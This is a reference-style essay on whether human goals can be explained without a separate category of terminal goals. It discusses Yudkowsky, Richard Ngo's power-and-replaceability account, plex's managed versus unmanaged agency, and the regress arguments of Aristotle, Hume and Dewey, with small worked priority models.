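# Whether human goals can be explained without a special category of terminal goals

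## What a terminal goal is, and what doing without the category would mean

Philosophers call a goal instrumental if a person pursues it because she believes it will bring about something else she wants. Many goals are instrumental, such as a commuter's goal of buying a train ticket, which she would drop if the trains were free. A terminal goal, also called a final goal, an intrinsic desire or an end in itself, is something a person pursues for its own sake. People seem to want some things this way, such as the company of a friend or the end of a toothache.

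The distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is at least as old as Aristotle. But JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek write in *Terminal Value* (2014), a reference entry on the AI research website Alignment Forum, that it is not known whether people have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has put forward a rival view that does without the terminal category. On this relational account, goals differ only in how much power they have over one another and in how easily each can be replaced.

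### One chain of means and ends

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, describes someone who wants chocolate. A supermarket a mile away sells it, so he wants to drive there. He has to open the car door to get in, and he needs his keys to open it, so he puts them in his pocket. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, and he takes the keys back out. The news was not about keys or car doors, yet he immediately stops wanting to open the door, get into the car or drive. He still wants chocolate, so he phones to order a chocolate pizza.

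According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. A goal in this sense need not show in behaviour, since someone can crave a mango but have none in the house and not feel like going out. The condition about belief excludes tics, since a woman who tends to stutter does not thereby want to stutter. The philosopher Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample to the theory. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief makes him so nervous that he serves in exactly that way. He is disposed to do what he thinks will produce a double fault, but he does not want one. Cases like this can mislead anyone who infers goals from behaviour.

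Yudkowsky first tries to separate the two kinds of goal with the example of a sick sister. Her brother wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her pneumonia; if he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it from her. His wish that she live does not depend on a further result in this way. Yudkowsky then raises the objection that the brother would withhold the drug if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, so his wish to save her seems to depend on its consequences after all. Yudkowsky replies that he would "go off and cry for a while". The crying is good evidence that the brother still wants his sister to live and that something larger has outweighed that want, since a man who had stopped wanting it would have nothing to cry about.

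A small model makes the difference exact. Give the outcome "sister lives" a utility of 1 and "sister dies" a utility of 0. Suppose the brother believes that she has a 90 per cent chance of living with penicillin and a 30 per cent chance without it. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability given that action, all added together:

- with penicillin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
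- without penicillin: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

He gives her penicillin. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that doing without it cures the disease, the probabilities would change and he would withhold the drug, but the utilities of 1 and 0 would stay the same. Terminal goals are represented by the utilities. A planner works out instrumental goals from the probabilities, or more precisely from the network of causes and effects. Instrumental goals are useful because planning by way of "get into the car" is quicker than comparing every possible sequence of movements. In such a system the two kinds of goal are entirely distinct, and Yudkowsky compares them to two data types in a programming language that doesn't allow conversion between them. He doubts that people are built like this, however, and describes the human version as a "mishmash" in which "we should ban guns"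 and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of belief.

### Four things that "terminal" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that the word carries several claims at once, and a goal can satisfy one of them without the others.

A terminal goal is sometimes described as the last answer to a series of "why?" questions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), a questioner asks why it is good to help people in need. The other person answers that it is good for their needs to be satisfied, and then that this is good because it brings them pleasure. Asked what is good about that, the other person at some point says "it just is", and the questions stop. The example is about goodness, but people explain their own wants in the same way. However, people also run out of reasons because they have forgotten them or never knew them. For example, a man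 who never swims after lunch explains only that one simply doesn't, but he gets into the water when his doctor tells him that it is harmless. He had been avoiding it because of a belief about cramp, although he didn't give that as his reason.

A stricter sense, used in the penicillin example, defines a terminal goal as a want that survives a change of belief about its consequences. The swimmer's rule fails this standard, but a miser's love of money can meet it. Asked why he saves, the miser may say it is for a rainy day or his old age, so saving is not the last reason he gives. Yet he goes on saving even after he is convinced that his pension will cover both, so the want survives although he describes it as a means.

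Another claim is that the mind stores or processes terminal goals differently from instrumental ones, as Yudkowsky's programming language would. Questioning a person or changing her beliefs doesn't settle whether this is true. Someone who reaches for the light switch during a power cut is acting out of habit, and habits may well have their own mechanism, but if asked she would say that she wanted light. So a difference in processing need not mark out what a person wants for its own sake. The miser may be the reverse case. He wants money for its own sake, but as far as his behaviour shows, the same mechanism could produce both his desire for money and anyone else's wish to have enough for the rent.

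Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire suggests what evidence about machinery would look like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder holds that a single brain structure, the reward system that releases dopamine, causes the action, the pleasure and some of the attention that go with wanting something. He concludes that to desire a thing is to use representations of it to drive a form of unconscious learning. Carolyn Morillo identified the activity of the same structure with pleasure itself, but rats deprived of their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, which is evidence against her view. Schroeder and Morillo disagree about what desire in general is, so neither theory, as stated, shows that terminal and instrumental desires run on separate systems. Their disagreement does show that the question belongs to neuroscience as well as philosophy.

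Finally, a terminal goal can change, although people sometimes speak as if it couldn't. Permanence is the easiest of the senses to separate from the others. Someone who wants chocolate purely for its own sake can lose that desire for good after a bout of food poisoning. A goal can also last without being terminal, as when a tenant wants money every month of her adult life only to pay the rent. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek call human terminal values changeable and often mutually contradictory, which makes sense only if "terminal" does not mean "permanent".

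### What people pursue and what is worth pursuing

What people want is a separate question from what they ought to want, but the two are easy to confuse because phrases like "good in itself" and "for its own sake" are used for both. The standard remedy comes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), which is about value, the kind of goodness that marks a thing as "worthy of choice". She argues that philosophers had merged two distinctions. One is between final goods, which people value for their own sakes, and instrumental goods, such as tools, money and chores, which they value for the sake of something else. The other is between intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from some other source. On her view, it is a mistake to treat "intrinsic" and "instrumental" as opposites, since each belongs to a different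 pair.

Everybody wants happiness for its own sake, but Kant held that it is good only when accompanied by a good will, so a final good can be extrinsic. Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, collects cases where what people value differs from what has value. A child loves a tattered teddy bear for its own sake although the bear has no value. A schemer treats people, who have value in themselves, as mere means. Penicillin could cure infections for thousands of years before anyone valued it for that.

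In *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007), the philosopher Michael Pakaluk complained that one of Korsgaard's contrasts concerns how people value things, while the other concerns what value things have. He took this mismatch as a sign that something had gone wrong. The mismatch is useful for the study of motivation, because only the first contrast is about psychology. Even if no human goal belonged to a special terminal kind, friendship might still be good in itself. And if nothing were good in itself, a miser would still hoard, and his hoarding would still need an explanation.

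Langton also describes a man, Rudolph, who treasures his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. He values the ring for the sake of something else, so it is not an end, but he does not value it for its effects, so it is not a means either. "Instrumental" and "terminal", as defined at the start, therefore do not cover every case. A goal can depend on another goal by standing for it, and anyone looking for terminal goals has to rule out that kind of dependence as well as the instrumental kind.

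### Reward, value and the removal test

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, has terms for part of this distinction. Reward is what a state yields immediately, and value is the total reward expected from that state onward. Having car keys in your pocket yields no reward, but it has value as long as there is chocolate at the supermarket. News of the earthquake removes that value without changing how rewarding it is to eat chocolate.

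The earthquake is also a small example of the removal test, in which one takes away what a goal is believed to serve and sees whether the person still pursues the goal. The driver's wish to have his keys fails at once. The earthquake doesn't test his wish for chocolate, because it destroyed a supply of chocolate without changing whatever chocolate does for him. Testing that wish would mean removing the taste, perhaps with a heavy cold, or the comfort, and seeing whether he still phoned for the pizza.

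What a result shows depends on which of the four senses is in question.

| Sense of "terminal" | The person goes on pursuing the goal | The person drops the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Last answer to "why?" | If she had named a further purpose, it was not the whole story | If she had said "it just is", she was wrong about her own reasons |
| Survives a change of belief about consequences | Evidence for it, as far as the consequence removed is concerned | Evidence against it |
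| Separate storage or processing | Fits, but so does a routine that has not caught up with the news | Leaves the matter open unless separate storage is supposed to shield a want from such news |
| Never changes | The goal has outlasted one change, and no more than that | Refuted for this goal |

Both outcomes need interpretation. A goal that survives may have had a second purpose that nobody removed. A driver who also needs milk, for example, will set off for the supermarket whether or not there is an earthquake. The goal may also survive only briefly. People reach for dead light switches in the first hour of a power cut and much less by the third day, so it helps to run the test for longer and see whether the pursuit fades.

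The disappearance of a goal also doesn't show whether it was terminal. Korsgaard's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates it, is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, a luxurious instrument that people value for its own sake on condition that it is useful. If someone drills a hole in the pan, its owner may lose interest, just as she would if she had valued it only as a means to fried eggs. One way to tell the difference is to offer to swap her intact pan for a plain one that cooks just as well. Someone who wanted only the eggs would have no reason to refuse. The brother with the penicillin raises a different problem, since he gives up saving his sister while wanting to save her as much as ever. A fair test has to distinguish a want that has gone from one that is outweighed by a stronger want, and often the only sign is whether the person takes the first chance to resume.

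### The question

The chocolate example can be described without the word "terminal". The wish for the keys depends heavily on the wish for chocolate, so a person who stopped wanting chocolate would put the keys back on the hook. Giving up the keys would hardly affect the wish for chocolate, and the keys are easy to replace, since a telephone does the same job. Someone who knew these relations among all of a person's goals could predict much of what that person would do. The question is whether this relational account can predict what people pursue, drop and defend as well as an account that adds a terminal kind of goal.

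The dispute is over the middle two of the four senses. The first is compatible with the relational account, because some answer will always come last when people explain themselves, and coming last is a position in a chain. Neither side needs terminal goals to be permanent, since people's deepest wants often change. But the relational account leaves something out if some human wants persist when everything they could serve or stand for has gone, and neither other goals nor the difficulty of replacing those wants explains why. Separate machinery for terminal goals would also count against the account, provided that knowing about the machinery improved predictions.

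## The proposal that goals differ only in power and replaceability

Richard Ngo set out the relational account in a short post, online by 2 February 2026, on the discussion site LessWrong. He begins by imagining an attempt to sort genes into instrumental and terminal ones from the perspective of evolution. Instrumental genes would encode traits that help an organism reproduce, and terminal genes would be the "payload" that organisms hand down for its own sake.

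Ngo grants that calling some genes terminal sounds silly, but the classification makes some correct predictions. Some genes matter so much to survival that they hardly ever change. His examples are the genes for chlorophyll in plants and, in animals, those for making ATP, the molecule that cells use for energy. A biologist who called the chlorophyll genes terminal would expect a plant's other genes to evolve in ways that help pass on the chlorophyll genes, and Ngo says they do. Yet he thinks no genes are terminal. Some genes evolved first, and natural selection then favoured later genes that worked well with them. A substitute for one of the early genes might work equally well, but evolution is unlikely to find one that doesn't break whatever depends on the original.

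The warning about inference applies to people, whatever biologists make of the example. A biographer might predict most of what a woman does by assuming that she wants her father's approval for its own sake, but good predictions wouldn't show that the assumption is true. She may still care about his approval because she chose her career and city years ago with it in mind, and couldn't stop caring now without unsettling both.

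According to Ngo, human values develop much as genomes do. Children have some early values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies then "become crystallized", and people look for further strategies to achieve them. A child who wants praise may practise the piano to get it, come to care about playing well, and then start saving for a better instrument. Ngo thinks one can describe the resulting goals by which ones "have power over" others, which are easiest to replace, and so on, without supposing that some have an extra quality of being terminal.

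Ngo thinks the concept is mainly useful for describing people who have changed their goals to make the distinction sharper. In that sense he calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Someone who decides she lives for a single cause may start to treat her friendships as rest that helps her work for it, and drop the ones that don't help. If Ngo is right, the distinction should be sharpest in people who think about their goals in these terms, but he offers no evidence that it is.

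Ngo also discusses how to settle conflicts between goals, and informally suggests looking for compromises that let them cooperate. He also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of agents that first gather resources and later use them to pursue terminal goals. His claim about what human goals are like doesn't depend on either of these points.

### Two goals that support each other

The following example is this reference's own illustration of Ngo's idea. Anna doesn't care for singing, but she joins a choir to see more of her friend Ruth, who sings in it. She now has two goals that support each other, because she goes to choir for the friendship and the evenings there keep the friendship going.

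Let p₁ be the priority she gives to the friendship and p₂ the priority she gives to the choir, meaning how much trouble she will take over each. Suppose that each goal receives support equal to half the priority of the other. Suppose also that the friendship has 3 units of underived priority, which is priority that no other current goal supplies, and that the choir has none. Then:

- p₁ = 0.5 × p₂ + 3
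- p₂ = 0.5 × p₁ + 0

The solution is p₁ = 4 and p₂ = 2. With more goals, the equations keep the same form, and p = Sp + b is shorthand for all of them. Here p is the list of priorities, S is a table of the support each goal gives to each of the others, and b is the list of underived priorities, which for Anna is (3, 0).

If Anna and Ruth fall out for good, the choir loses its only support and its priority drops from 2 to 0. If the choir closes instead, the friendship's priority drops only from 4 to 3. The power of one goal over another is the change in the second goal's priority when the first disappears, so the friendship has a power of 2 over the choir, and the choir has a power of 1 over the friendship. The rate of support is 0.5 in both directions, so the whole difference between the two goals comes from b.

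If Anna starts to enjoy singing after a year, the choir gains 1 unit of its own. Both priorities rise, to about 4.67 and 3.33. If the friendship then ends, she keeps singing, with a priority of 1.

| Underived priority (friendship, choir) | Priorities with both goals | Choir, if the friendship ends | Friendship, if the choir closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 4, 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 1 | 4.67, 3.33 | 1 | 3 |
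| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replaceability changes as well. In her first year, Anna could switch from the choir to a book club without losing anything, provided that Ruth went to it. Once she enjoys singing, she would lose that enjoyment by switching. A replacement for the friendship would have to provide 3 units of its own, and new friendships don't usually provide that much.

The bottom row of the table describes a person with no underived priority. Each goal then has half the priority of the other, which is possible only if both are zero. Starting from 4 and 2, and repeatedly calculating each priority from the other, one gets 1 and 2, then 1 and 0.5, then 0.25 and 0.5, and so on toward zero. If each goal passed on all of its priority instead of half, the equations would become p₁ = p₂ and p₂ = p₁, which any equal pair satisfies, whether 3 and 3 or 300 and 300. Full mutual support therefore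 fixes the ratio of the two priorities but not their level, so nobody could work out from it how much Anna would do for Ruth.

These results depend on the equations being linear. Suppose instead that each goal passed on 1.2 times its priority to the other, up to a ceiling of 10 because time is limited. Both goals would then rise from any small starting priority to 10 and stay there without any underived priority, although removing either would still reduce the other to zero. So the existence of lasting goals doesn't prove that any of them has underived priority, and the removal test offers better evidence.

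The term b is what remains of a goal's priority after subtracting the power of the other goals over it. For the choir in Anna's second year, b is 3.33 minus 2.33, or 1. A critic could object that b is neither power nor replaceability, and that Ngo therefore needs a third ingredient, but he leaves his list open. He and his critics could still disagree about whether b marks a separate kind of goal.

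A believer in terminal goals could call a goal terminal whenever its underived priority is above zero. By that rule, singing became terminal for Anna as soon as she enjoyed it slightly, even by 0.01 units. A defender of the relational account would reply that the share of a goal's priority that is underived is more informative. That share is 30 per cent for singing in the second year. For the friendship it falls from 75 to 64 per cent, although Anna's underived wish for Ruth's company hasn't changed. Shares can take any value, and they depend on a person's history, since Anna would never have discovered singing without Ruth. The case for a separate category of terminal goals would be stronger if most human goals had shares close to 0 or 100 per cent, or if some underived priority came from a source that pursuing other goals could never create.

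### Beliefs and tastes

One of Ngo's readers objected that some goals, such as eating chocolate, are clearly terminal because they don't rest on a belief. A man who eats spinach only for his health might well stop if he learned that it did him no good, but he likes chocolate even though he knows the sugar is bad for him. The reader added that a goal that rests on a belief can be mistaken, because the belief can be false or unjustified. Liking chocolate can't be mistaken in that way, although it can conflict with the man's other tastes.

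A defender of the relational account can easily explain the spinach example. The man's belief connects his goal of being healthy to his goal of eating spinach, so it determines one of the numbers in S. When he changes his mind, that number falls to zero, which lowers the priority of eating spinach. The same explanation applies to the car keys in Yudkowsky's earthquake example.

The wish for chocolate is harder to explain, because no change to S removes it. A defender of the proposal has to accept that this wish has some underived priority, but can add that such priority can appear and disappear. After ten years of eating spinach for his health, the man may have come to like it. His goal then rests partly on a belief and partly on a taste, and it is hard to see what he would learn by classifying it as one kind or the other. The objection shows that the proposal needs b, but it doesn't divide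 goals into two groups, since one goal can depend on both belief and taste. It also counts against the self-fulfilling prophecy as a complete explanation, because small children like sweets long before they have any opinion about terminal goals.

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that terminal and instrumental goals differ in form. They imagine a baker whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. The baker won't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, or if the leftover eggs end up on the floor. But there is no cocoa powder in the house, so the baker has to get some. Getting cocoa matters only as far as it helps with the cake, so the baker mustn't trade the eggs for it or wreck the oven in the process. On this view, an instrumental goal is a task together with constraints that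 keep it from interfering with the rest of the plan, while a terminal goal like the cake has no such constraints.

This works for the baker because he wants only one thing. A person who wants many things has to restrict how she pursues each of them. Anna would do a lot for Ruth, but she wouldn't miss her sister's wedding for a choir concert. The restrictions on an errand also give other goals power over it, which Ngo proposes to measure. So Wentworth and Lorell identify a real difference in form for an agent with a single goal, but in people the difference is in how many constraints a goal is under and how tight they are.

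Another of Ngo's readers defends the category of terminal goals, in the sense of goals that give the last answer to "why?". When this reader asks why a post is worth finishing, the last reason is that it is "intrinsically beautiful". The reader calls the wish for beauty terminal because many of the projects that serve it could change while the wish stayed the same. Ngo could agree with all of this and call the projects easily replaced. The reader also admits that writing has both instrumental and terminal qualities, as one would expect if goals got their priority from several sources at once.

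### How new goals arise

Ngo's claim that strategies crystallise into goals is separate from his description of goals, and it is easier to find exceptions to it. A reader pointed out that many people never come to love their jobs. A man may drive a delivery van for thirty years to pay for his house and support his children, organise his sleep and holidays around his shifts, and resign the day he wins the lottery. If strategies regularly turned into goals, we would expect the job to have become one of his goals by then.

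The relational description fits the driver well. His need for money has complete power over his wish to work, so when he no longer needs money, he no longer wishes to work. The job also has great power over his other habits and would have been difficult to replace before the lottery win, which shows that a goal can be entrenched without having any priority of its own. But Ngo doesn't explain why the van driver's strategy remained only a strategy while the pianist's became something she cared about. Until someone does, "crystallisation" is a name for what happens to some means and not others, without an account of why. Yudkowsky writes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that he rarely notices people losing track of plans they devised themselves. If he is right, most everyday means never crystallise.

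The same reader noted the opposite case, in which people love something after trying it once, for no instrumental reason. Someone whose cousin takes him to a climbing wall may go back every week for the rest of his life, though he had no earlier strategy that could crystallise into a goal. The best reply is that climbing serves wants he already had, perhaps for excitement or company, even though he had no belief that it would. One could test this by offering him other exciting things to do with the same people. The reply is correct if he takes them up and forgets the wall, but if he keeps going back, climbing became a goal in its own right in a single afternoon.

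Even when the reply succeeds, it only pushes the explanation back to the wish for excitement, and eventually to the "early values" with which Ngo's story begins. He doesn't say where those come from. In Anna's linear equations, every goal's priority falls to zero unless some goal has priority that isn't derived from other goals, and a newborn's hunger is a much better candidate for that than anything a child works out later. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, comes close to Ngo's view by explaining most human values as instrumental, but it treats sex as a hard case. That position would still leave a very short list of terminal goals, while Ngo wants to do without any.

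Ngo's gene analogy suggests that the most deeply rooted goals are the oldest and that later ones change more easily. A reader replied that this may hold within one life but probably fails across a population, because competition pushes very different people towards the same instrumental goals, while what they want for its own sake can vary more. If one person wants to paint and another wants to breed horses, both will want money. Money is the more predictable goal, though neither of them would miss it if paint and horses were free. Ngo can drop the link with age without much damage to the proposal, since neither power nor replaceability has to depend on when a goal began.

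Another suggestion is that growth runs in the opposite direction, from values to lower-level drives. One reader's best guess, offered without experimental evidence, was that the brain infers its own values much as it makes inferences about the world, looking for a fairly simple and consistent set, and then adjusts its drives to fit. If so, a value that someone arrives at late could reshape wants she has had since childhood. This would suit the relational account, because a goal's influence would come from its place among the others and not from its origin.

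### Goals as employees

Some of the discussion concerned whether it makes sense for a mind to create new goals. A critic argued that existing goals can all benefit from bargaining with one another, but that every new goal is bad for them because it competes with them. Ngo replied that a new goal is no more purely bad for existing goals than a new employee is for the current staff. He assumes that a person can't create a goal without making it terminal in some sense, just as a company can't hire anyone without giving them some influence over its culture.

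Anna's choir shows that either of them can be right. Joining it raised the priority of the friendship from 3 to 4. But suppose Ruth leaves the choir after Anna has come to enjoy it, and rehearsals take up the evenings when they could meet. The choir now has only its own 1 unit of priority. If each unit lowers the friendship's priority by 0.5, that priority falls to 2.5, lower than if Anna had never learned to like singing.

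The critic accepted that a new goal may be worth its drawbacks if the work can't be done any other way, but asked why it couldn't be. In small cases, people can work out what to do directly from what they want. Someone who is thirsty can plan a trip to the kitchen without forming a lasting attachment to kitchens. Why should larger plans be different? One possible answer is that nobody can hold a ten-year plan in mind every morning, so a medical student does better if she cares about anatomy itself. That would explain why such goals are useful, but it wouldn't show that the student has to go on caring about anatomy after she gives up medicine, as Ngo's assumption requires.

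Another reader thought a company was a better comparison than a genome. The founders hire people to help them, those people hire others, and eventually the company has six layers of middle management. In the same way, evolution or learning gives a person some goals, and she forms subgoals to serve them. She usually drops a subgoal when it stops being useful, but some are hard to get rid of, and the original goals can fade or be overpowered by other goals. The reader gave the example of someone whose job rewards lying. He reasons that honesty was only ever a means to an end and begins to deceive people for the greater good, overruling the conscience that had made honesty one of his top-level goals in childhood.

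A company may find an employee hard to dismiss for different reasons. One manager keeps his job because only he understands the payroll system, and he becomes dispensable as soon as someone else learns it. Another keeps hers because she owns a third of the shares. A goal is like the payroll manager if other goals merely depend on it, and like the shareholder if it has acquired underived priority. From outside, both kinds of goal look like subgoals that have become permanent. Offering a substitute that serves the same purpose would distinguish them, as it did with the enamelled frying pan.

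The same reader doubted that the growth of new goals is desirable. A small research charity that turns into a giant corporation also acquires rich new goals, such as outcompeting its rivals and paying its executives large bonuses. The reader argued that the founders should surely press a button that prevented this drift at no cost and later directed all the accumulated resources to the original mission. That may be right, but people don't have such a button, and Ngo's descriptive claim is about people as they are. The thought experiment does show why someone might want her goals to divide sharply into ends and means, even if they don't now.

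Companies also provide a counterexample to the idea that means, once established, stay mixed up with ends. In the 1970s economists complained that American managers were running firms for their own comfort. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that the social responsibility of business was to increase its profits, and in 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed the conflict between managers and owners. Firms then began to pay executives in shares to align their interests with those of the owners. A reader of Ngo's post took this as a model for individual people, who might get better with practice at making their instrumental goals serve their terminal ones. The relational account can describe such a reform as a shift of power, but the reformers needed some idea of whom the firm was meant to serve. A person trying to reform her own goals would likewise need some idea of what she ultimately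 wants.

### Managed and unmanaged goals

*managed vs unmanaged agency*, a reply to Ngo by the pseudonymous writer plex, proposes a different replacement for the old distinction. For example, someone wants caffeine and decides on coffee, so part of his mind starts working on getting coffee. Then he finds the machine is broken and settles for tea. It would be a nuisance if the coffee-seeking process kept pushing him to walk to a café, and worse if it disrupted his other plans. Yet plex thinks any goal-directed process will behave like this unless something restrains it, because it selects actions by their predicted effect on its own goal.

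In plex's view, minds have therefore developed general methods for controlling such processes. A mind can confine a process to a limited task, hide some options from it, monitor it, punish it or shut it down. A goal controlled in these ways is managed. An unmanaged goal has no blind spots imposed by other processes, can resist pressure from them, and changes only with something like its own consent. The difference is one of degree, though plex reports that goals seem to fall into two loose clusters. Such clusters would matter a good deal to the dispute over b, since they would make the traditional terms useful even without a sharp boundary, but the only support for them so far is plex's personal observation.

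According to plex, a mind that closely manages its processes may have to rule out many harmless thoughts or actions to block a few unwanted ones, which makes those processes less capable. The alternative is to trust processes that already value honesty and cooperation and so don't need supervision.

Management makes the removal test harder to interpret, much as the brother's outweighed wish to save his sister did. In the choir example, Anna's wish to go disappears because nothing supports it any longer. On plex's account, a goal can have 1 unit of underived priority and still end up with none, if other goals subtract that unit. The two cases should be distinguishable when control weakens, because only the suppressed goal should return. If the man who settled for tea later finds himself walking to the café when he is tired and not paying attention, then his wish for coffee was not simply a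 product of his wish for caffeine.

Like the traditional picture, plex uses a tree, with unmanaged processes at the root and managed ones below them. A commenter noticed that the tree isn't necessary, because several processes could manage one another with none in overall charge, as Anna's two goals support each other. Another pointed out that "managed" suggests active control, which is absent when somebody makes tea every morning without thinking. A process may do its job simply because past selection left only processes that do.

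Other commenters doubted that a mind contains separate agents that need managing. They thought a person has one planning system, which works on different goals in turn. A former researcher in computational cognitive neuroscience supported this view, though he called the evidence indirect. He thinks that goals compete in parallel through the rewards people have learned to associate with each option, but that making a complex plan takes the whole system, so the mind can't make rival plans in the background. One commenter gave the example of a person trying to save money who wanted pizza and felt tempted to order it quickly, before he could notice the cost. A single planner whose attention keeps shifting is enough to explain this conflict.

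Not everyone agreed. One commenter thought self-deception about status was a clear case of subgoals working against each other. Plex's critics on this point still kept part of the distinction. The former neuroscience researcher said that some human goals are plainly subgoals, while others are equals, and a person's current needs determine which comes first. For instance, someone who is full but thirsty expects little reward from food, although her beliefs about food haven't changed since before lunch. In Anna's equations, that would be a change in b that no other goal had caused.

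## Philosophical arguments on whether reasons for action must end somewhere

In Anna's linear equations, every priority falls to zero unless at least one goal has some priority that doesn't come from the others. Philosophers reached a similar conclusion long ago by asking what happens when someone keeps giving reasons for what she does.

### The regress argument

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (I.2) that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". David Hume gives an example in the first appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man who is asked why he exercises answers that he wants to keep his health. When asked why he wants health, he replies that sickness is painful. If he is then asked why he hates pain, Hume thinks he can't give a reason, because he doesn't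 hate it for the sake of anything else. The man might instead have said that he needs his health to do his job, that he works for money, and that money buys pleasure. Hume thinks it would be absurd to ask him why he wants pleasure.

The argument has five steps:

1. People want things.
2. Whatever a person wants, she wants for its own sake, for the sake of something else she wants, or both.
3. If she wanted nothing for its own sake, her reasons would either go on for ever or lead back to where they began.
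4. Reasons that go on for ever or lead back to where they began can't account for her wanting anything.
5. So she wants at least one thing for its own sake.

Premise 3 also covers a web of goals in which each serves several others, because anyone who follows the reasons through a finite web without reaching a stopping point will eventually return to an earlier goal. Premise 4 is the one that needs testing.

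### Chains, circles and webs

No one can hold infinitely many wants in mind. A person might produce a new reason every time someone asked for one, but a reason he invents on the spot isn't what made him go running. An endless chain would also require stronger and stronger wants for more and more distant goals. Suppose that each goal receives half the priority of the goal it serves, as in Anna's case, and has none of its own. If the wish to exercise has a priority of 1, the goal it serves must have 2, the next must have 4, and the goal ten steps along must have 1,024.

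A chain that runs through many lives seems more realistic. For example, each generation of a family could save all it can for the next, with nobody ever spending the money. But a grandmother in this family saves because she wants her children to be rich, and she may well have no further reason. The saving could therefore continue indefinitely without anyone having an endless series of reasons.

Circular reasons do occur in ordinary life. A man rents an expensive flat to be near his office and keeps his job to pay for the flat. If he noticed that he had no other reason for either, he might give up both. Or he might find that he likes living this way, in which case he wants the whole arrangement for its own sake, and his reasons end there.

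He might also carry on. Two goals that strengthen each other enough can last without any underived priority, as a variant of the choir example showed, so premise 4 is too strong as a claim about what keeps wants going. But something still has to give one of the goals its first small priority. Perhaps the man once liked the neighbourhood, although he no longer notices it.

When goals support one another in a web, they may also have some priority that doesn't derive from other goals, but it can be hard to see. Suppose a woman has fifty goals. Each has 0.1 units of priority of its own and receives support equal to 90 per cent of the average priority of the others. Every goal then has a priority of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. If she lost forty-nine of them, the priority of the remaining one would drop from 1 to 0.1. Hume would be right that her reasons end somewhere, but they would end partly in every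 goal, and no single goal would stand out as the one the rest serve.

### What follows from the argument

The argument shows that a person who wants anything must, at some point, have had a want that she didn't derive from her other wants, but it doesn't show that this want lasts. Hume's runner may exercise for his health at forty and for the pleasure of running at sixty.

Even if every chain of reasons stops somewhere, the chains need not all stop at the same place. Aristotle discusses a single highest good, and Elizabeth Anscombe complained in *Intention* (1957) that he seems to pass from "every chain stops somewhere" to "there is somewhere that every chain stops". Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle made this mistake. Hume's example avoids it, since one of the runner's chains stops at avoiding pain and the other at pleasure.

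The argument also doesn't divide goals into two groups. In his 1994 essay *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz imagines waking up and wanting to run two miles. He may want to run for its own sake, to become healthier, or to get some exercise. In the last case, running isn't exactly a means to exercise, because running two miles is what getting exercise consists of that morning. Schmidtz calls an end of this sort constitutive. Someone can want the same run for all three reasons at once, which is why premise 2 has to include the words "or both".

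A person can come to want something by reasoning from another aim and still want it for its own sake. K. L. Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes a diner who wants something light and vegetarian. The only such dish on the menu is a salad, and the diner decides that it would be quite nice. He reasoned from a general aim to a particular dish, but he now wants to eat the salad for its own sake. Knowing how someone arrived at a want therefore doesn't tell us whether it is instrumental.

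In a second sense of the word, a "reason" is something that counts in favour of an action whether or not anyone cares about it. Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of Annabel, who cares about nothing but her career. She has a reason to feed her two-year-old, and so a reason to buy food, although feeding the child isn't one of her goals. But a would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to poison someone merely by making the death his goal. The regress argument set out above is about wants, and a series of wants can end in a goal, such as killing someone, that provides no reason in this second sense.

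A want that doesn't come from another want may still have a cause. A doctor could tell the runner a lot about why he hates pain, but the explanation would be about nerves, not his other goals.

### Dewey on means and ends

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) argued that people settle their ends and means together, rather than first having ends and then looking for means. He also held that every result a person achieves becomes a condition of what she does next, so means and ends form a continuum.

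Dewey's account of how goals begin offers an unusual answer to Hume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that a newborn cries from hunger without any idea of getting food. The baby learns that crying brings milk and later cries in order to be fed. Dewey calls only the later motive a desire. The earlier one is an impulse, and impulses can attach to many different ends. A small child will eat nearly anything, for example, but learns to crave some foods and find others disgusting. If Dewey is right, a person's reasons lead back to impulses, which drive her but are not goals.

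A believer in terminal goals can reply that a newborn isn't indifferent to what happens, since it turns towards faces and spits out anything bitter. It also seems to seek relief from hunger, whether or not it has an idea of relief. The disagreement is partly about whether the word "goal" implies having an idea of what is sought. But Dewey also makes the substantive claim that the earliest sources of action settle much less about later goals than a list of inborn terminal goals would suggest.

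Dewey (1938) distinguished the idea of a result that guides someone's action, which he called an end-in-view, from the result itself. A man's idea of the house he is going to build, he writes, is a means of directing the work, not the finished house. An end-in-view is therefore a kind of tool, and people can change it if it works badly.

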